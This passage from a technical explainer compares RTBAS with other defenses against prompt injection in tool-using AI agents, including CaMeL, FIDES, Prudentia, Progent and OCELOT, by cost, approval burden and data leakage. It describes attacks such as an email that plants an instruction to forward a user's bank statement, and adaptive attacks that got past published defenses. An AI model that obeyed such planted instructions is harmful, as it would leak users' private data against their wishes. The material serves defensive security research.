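| Tool Filter | 4.9 seconds | 1,505 | $0.009 |
| RTBAS with attention screener | 8.7 seconds | 5,049 | $0.028 |
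| RTBAS with LM judge | 9.7 seconds | 5,852 | $0.032 |

The extra cost comes from the attention screener's drafts and the LM judge's additional calls. Tool Filter adds only one call per user request and saves money overall, presumably because the agent's prompt no longer includes descriptions of tools it won't use.

An extra cent or two per task is cheap protection for someone's bank account. The extra four or five seconds may be more annoying, and the delay would grow in tasks with many steps, since the screener runs before each one. The prices use OpenAI's rates from early 2025, so they probably exclude the cost of running Phi-3-Mini, the small open model that computed the attention scores.

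Zhong and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for the draft or as the judge. In their early experiments, small local models struggled as general-purpose screeners, though they think training them for particular tasks might help.

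## How does RTBAS compare with other defenses, and what have later studies found?

Many defenses against prompt injection rely on a model to recognize or ignore an attack. Some use a detector to scan tool results for planted instructions, and others train the agent's own model to disregard them. Narisetty and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses of this kind. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to the defense got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In tests on coding agents, the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since surpassed by newer ones, rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with a hundred.

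RTBAS belongs to a second group of defenses, which check the model's actions instead of relying on it to resist attacks. Two others are CaMeL, from a team led by Edoardo Debenedetti, who also worked on AgentDojo, and FIDES, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Both build on programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to have a quarantined model without tools read untrusted text, so that the planning model, which has the tools, normally doesn't have to. When a tool returns something untrusted, the runtime stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread or ask the quarantined model a question about it. FIDES also lets the planner read a variable's contents, but then treats the planner's context as untrusted.

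FIDES hides untrusted text in variables until the planner opens them, while RTBAS lets its screener read everything and then hides what seems unnecessary. The FIDES planner decides whether to open a variable before reading its contents, so the text can't influence that decision. The RTBAS screener reads the text first, so the text of a hotel review might be able to make the screener judge the review irrelevant. FIDES has a milder form of this problem, because the planner may act on a short answer from the quarantined model, and the attacker's text can influence that answer.

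Hiding text from the model makes planning harder but leaves more of its later actions unrestricted. When the Microsoft researchers switched off the policy checks to isolate the effect of the added complexity, FIDES lost 6.3% in utility compared with a basic agent. With the checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1.

### One email, three systems

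Narisetty and colleagues give a useful test case in which a user asks an agent to "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar." Suppose the policy allows calendar changes only from a trusted context, and the email also contains a planted instruction to forward the user's bank statement.

In CaMeL, the planner writes a short program from the user's request alone. The program fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to check whether it is a meeting request, extracts the title and time, and creates the entry if it is one. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. The planted instruction can't add a step to the program. But the title and time come from a stranger, so a policy that requires trusted values will make the interpreter prompt the user.

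The FIDES planner works step by step. It receives the email as a variable, gets a yes or no from the quarantined model, and stores the title and time in other variables, which it passes to the calendar tool. FIDES labels also record each value's type, so a developer can decide that a yes or no is safe to act on. If the policy also allows untrusted text in the calendar entry, the agent can finish without asking the user. Otherwise, it asks the user here too.

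In RTBAS, the screener should mark the email's body as relevant. The model then reads all of it, including the planted instruction, and the context becomes untrusted, so the runtime prompts the user to confirm the calendar entry. If the model also tries to follow the planted instruction, the runtime prompts the user to confirm forwarding the bank statement, and approving that would be a much worse mistake. RTBAS can't show the model the meeting time while hiding the rest of the body unless the email tool has already put them in separate fields.

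In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. This version hides untrusted tool results by default. It shares some of its stated limitations with RTBAS. For example, a tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. With hiding turned off, one untrusted message makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to individual messages or fade over time. RTBAS tried to address this problem by working out a new label at every step.

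### How many approvals does a task need?

If the email contains a to-do list and the user asks the agent to do everything on it, the planner can't write the program in advance because the steps are in the email. FIDES has to open the variable, and then it behaves much like RTBAS and asks the user about every call that needs a trusted context, so a list of ten items could lead to ten questions.

This example comes from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Prudentia, an agent that builds on FIDES but tells the planner about the labels and policies and makes it justify opening a variable. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the whole email once. The email then counts as trusted, and the ten calls run without further questions.

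Kolluri and colleagues propose two ways to measure the burden on the user. The first, human-in-the-loop load, is the total number of calls that need approval across all the tasks an agent completes. The second is the task completion rate with at most k approvals per task:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 is what the agent can do alone, and TCR@∞ is what it can do with a user who approves everything.

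They use these measures to object to how RTBAS, CaMeL and FIDES reported how much the defenses hinder an agent. No one approved the defended agents' calls, so any call that failed the policy check was blocked. The undefended agent ran every call, as if a user had approved them all. Real products often ask for approval before consequential actions, so the fair comparison is with an agent that has to ask.

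Their AgentDojo results show how much this matters. The figures are averages over five runs without attacks:

| Agent | GPT-4o: approvals | GPT-4o: TCR@0 | GPT-4o: TCR@∞ | GPT-5: approvals | GPT-5: TCR@0 | GPT-5: TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 59.4 | 28.0% | 72.2% | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Naive tainting | 39.4 | 38.4% | 72.2% | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
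| FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3% | 56.3% | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 23.8 | 42.5% | 61.4% | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

With GPT-4o, naive tainting seems to cut task completion from 72% to 38% if the undefended agent gets unlimited approvals and the defended one gets none. If neither gets any, naive tainting raises completion from 28% to 38%. The objection applies to the AgentDojo tests of RTBAS, but less to the privacy tasks, where Zhong and colleagues also reported results for a user who approves everything.

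Prudentia did best with GPT-5, where it needed fewer than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES. With GPT-4o, the model used in the RTBAS tests, FIDES needed fewer approvals than Prudentia and completed more tasks without any, although it completed fewer tasks overall. A planner that has to reason about policies probably needs a fairly capable model. Such a planner also costs more. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, FIDES cost about four times as much as naive tainting, and Prudentia about ten times as much. In its own banking test, RTBAS cost roughly twice as much as an undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce costs.

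They did not run RTBAS, and its own AgentDojo scores can't replace a direct comparison because the two teams wrote their own labels and policies for the benchmark. A looser policy makes any defense appear to interfere less with the agent's tasks.

The approval counts also assume that the user judges every request correctly. This assumption matters more for Prudentia, because endorsing an email that contains a planted instruction would make the instruction trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2011 study of alerts in medical software and a 2016 study of security fatigue as evidence that frequent questions make people careless. Both studies support the general worry, but they predate agents like these and don't show how often someone would approve Mallory's transfer. Better approval prompts might help. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users where the data came from, and Microsoft's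 version names the tool and the label that caused the block.

### How good a signal is attention?

Two studies from 2026 reimplemented the attention method in RTBAS and compared it with newer ways to estimate what a model's output depends on.

The first, from DAPLab, introduced Geometric Information Flow (GIF), a measure of how far the next-token probabilities move when the model's internal representation of a piece of input is changed slightly. The researchers recorded runs by six open models and ranked the input tokens by their apparent influence on each tool call. They checked how many of the top-ranked tokens belonged to a planted instruction or to private data. If the ranking is good, that number should be higher in runs where the agent broke the rules than in runs where it didn't.

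They scored this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the averages across the six models, using the top 50 tokens:

| Benchmark | What it tests | RTBAS attention | GIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| MSB | Attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools | 0.76 | 0.92 |
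| AgentDAM | Privacy leaks by web agents | 0.57 | 0.75 |

With only the top five tokens, the attention method fell to between 0.53 and 0.56 on all three benchmarks, barely better than guessing. It did beat GIF on AgentDojo with one model, apparently Google's Gemma 4 31B, by 0.94 to 0.80. Few injections succeeded against that model, so the lead is based on a small number of attacks.

This test evaluated token rankings, not RTBAS as a whole. Because RTBAS also redacts, a poor ranking mostly makes it complete fewer tasks and ask needless questions. Still, the weak result on AgentDAM is consistent with the attention screener's difficulty in identifying which private data a call would reveal.

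Xu and colleagues ran the second comparison for Sightline, their own attention-based method. They tested how well each method identifies the prompt inputs that affect the output, using four small open models and prompts from 2,103 families of open-source projects. Unlike the DAPLab test, theirs included a trained LSTM classifier like the one in RTBAS. They scored each method by Macro-F1, which averages its accuracy on relevant and irrelevant inputs so that calling everything relevant would score only about 47. Sightline scored 81 to 87, RTBAS 73 to 74, and the better version of GIF 60 to 68.

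RTBAS did worse than GIF in one study and better in the other, probably in part because GIF measures sensitivity. When a model is almost certain of its answer, small changes to the input barely change the output, even if that input decided the answer. On the outputs where the models were most confident, RTBAS had an AUROC of 83% to 89%, compared with 63% to 75% for GIF. The studies also addressed different questions, and in each one the researchers' own method performed best, so the ranking of RTBAS and GIF remains unsettled. Both studies suggest that there are better signals than the original attention scores.

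Xu and colleagues also measured label creep directly. They replayed 120 steps from AgentDojo runs in which an agent was under attack, and set each method to miss about 5% of real dependencies. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, while RTBAS and five other methods each removed at most 15.7%. This is discouraging for a system designed to reduce label creep, but RTBAS can tolerate more misses than the test allowed because it has a redactor. For a method that only removes labels, each miss is a security hole.

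Neither study tested the LM-judge screener, though both tried language models in similar roles. When Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model, without training it for the task, it labeled about 99% of inputs relevant, which would bring back label creep. In the DAPLab study, GPT-5.5 averaged an AUROC of 0.87 at the top 50 tokens on a sample from the three benchmarks, close to GIF's 0.91, but cost about nine times as much. A strong judge may therefore screen better than attention, if its price is acceptable.

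### A comparison that included RTBAS as a defense

In *OCELOT*, Xie and Li (2026) ran RTBAS and CaMeL as complete defenses alongside their own system, which limits how much an outsider can infer about a user's secrets over a whole task. They measured leakage in bits, where each leaked bit doubles the outsider's chance of guessing the secret.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS leaked 1.74 bits and completed 70% of tasks, CaMeL leaked 0.71 bits and completed 52%, and OCELOT leaked 0.44 bits and completed 89%. On all five benchmarks tested, RTBAS leaked two to three times as much as CaMeL, but its task completion rate was 16 to 24 percentage points higher. RTBAS also exceeded a 4-bit limit in 16% of runs on the main benchmark, which CaMeL and OCELOT never did.

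Leakage of this kind doesn't necessarily contradict the RTBAS guarantee. RTBAS checks each call separately and either releases a piece of data in full or holds it back. An agent could give one company a postcode and another a birth date, with permission each time, and the two pieces of data together might identify the user. OCELOT keeps a running total of what has been disclosed and can release a vaguer version of the data, such as a birth year.

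The exact figures call for some caution because Xie and Li built their main benchmark from the same rules that OCELOT uses. CaMeL's 52% on AgentDojo is also far below the 77% that its developers reported under attack with a different model, so the choice of model and setup clearly matters a lot. The ranking of RTBAS and CaMeL is more believable, because CaMeL's stricter design would be expected to complete fewer tasks.

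### Attackers who know the defense

Narisetty and colleagues object that the main results for RTBAS, CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems come from fixed sets of attacks, chosen before the defenses existed. The twelve defenses that Nasr's team broke had also done well in tests of this kind. A fixed policy check should be harder to beat than a detector, but the RTBAS screener is a model, so an attacker can still target it.

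Their own experiment tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. Progent doesn't track where the data came from, and a language model writes its rules. They ran it on part of AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and repeated the study three times. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defense and 4.2% with Progent. An attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced task completion under the standard attack from 45% to 27%.

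That is mildly encouraging for defenses that check actions, but we can infer little about RTBAS from it. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one family of adaptive attack, and they think it may have failed partly because it was less persuasive to the agent. They also work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle as Progent. A comparable test of RTBAS would have to target its screener and count both the harmful calls that ran and the questions users had to answer.

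AgentDojo may no longer be the best benchmark for such a test. In the Progent experiment, no workspace attacks succeeded even without a defense, because the agent read the planted instructions but continued with the user's task. Few injections succeeded against Gemma 4 31B either. Attacks that an undefended agent already ignores cannot be used to measure how well a defense works. The agent in RTBAS's 2025 test was more vulnerable, so repeating the test with a current model could produce an equally good security score merely because the model ignores the attacks.
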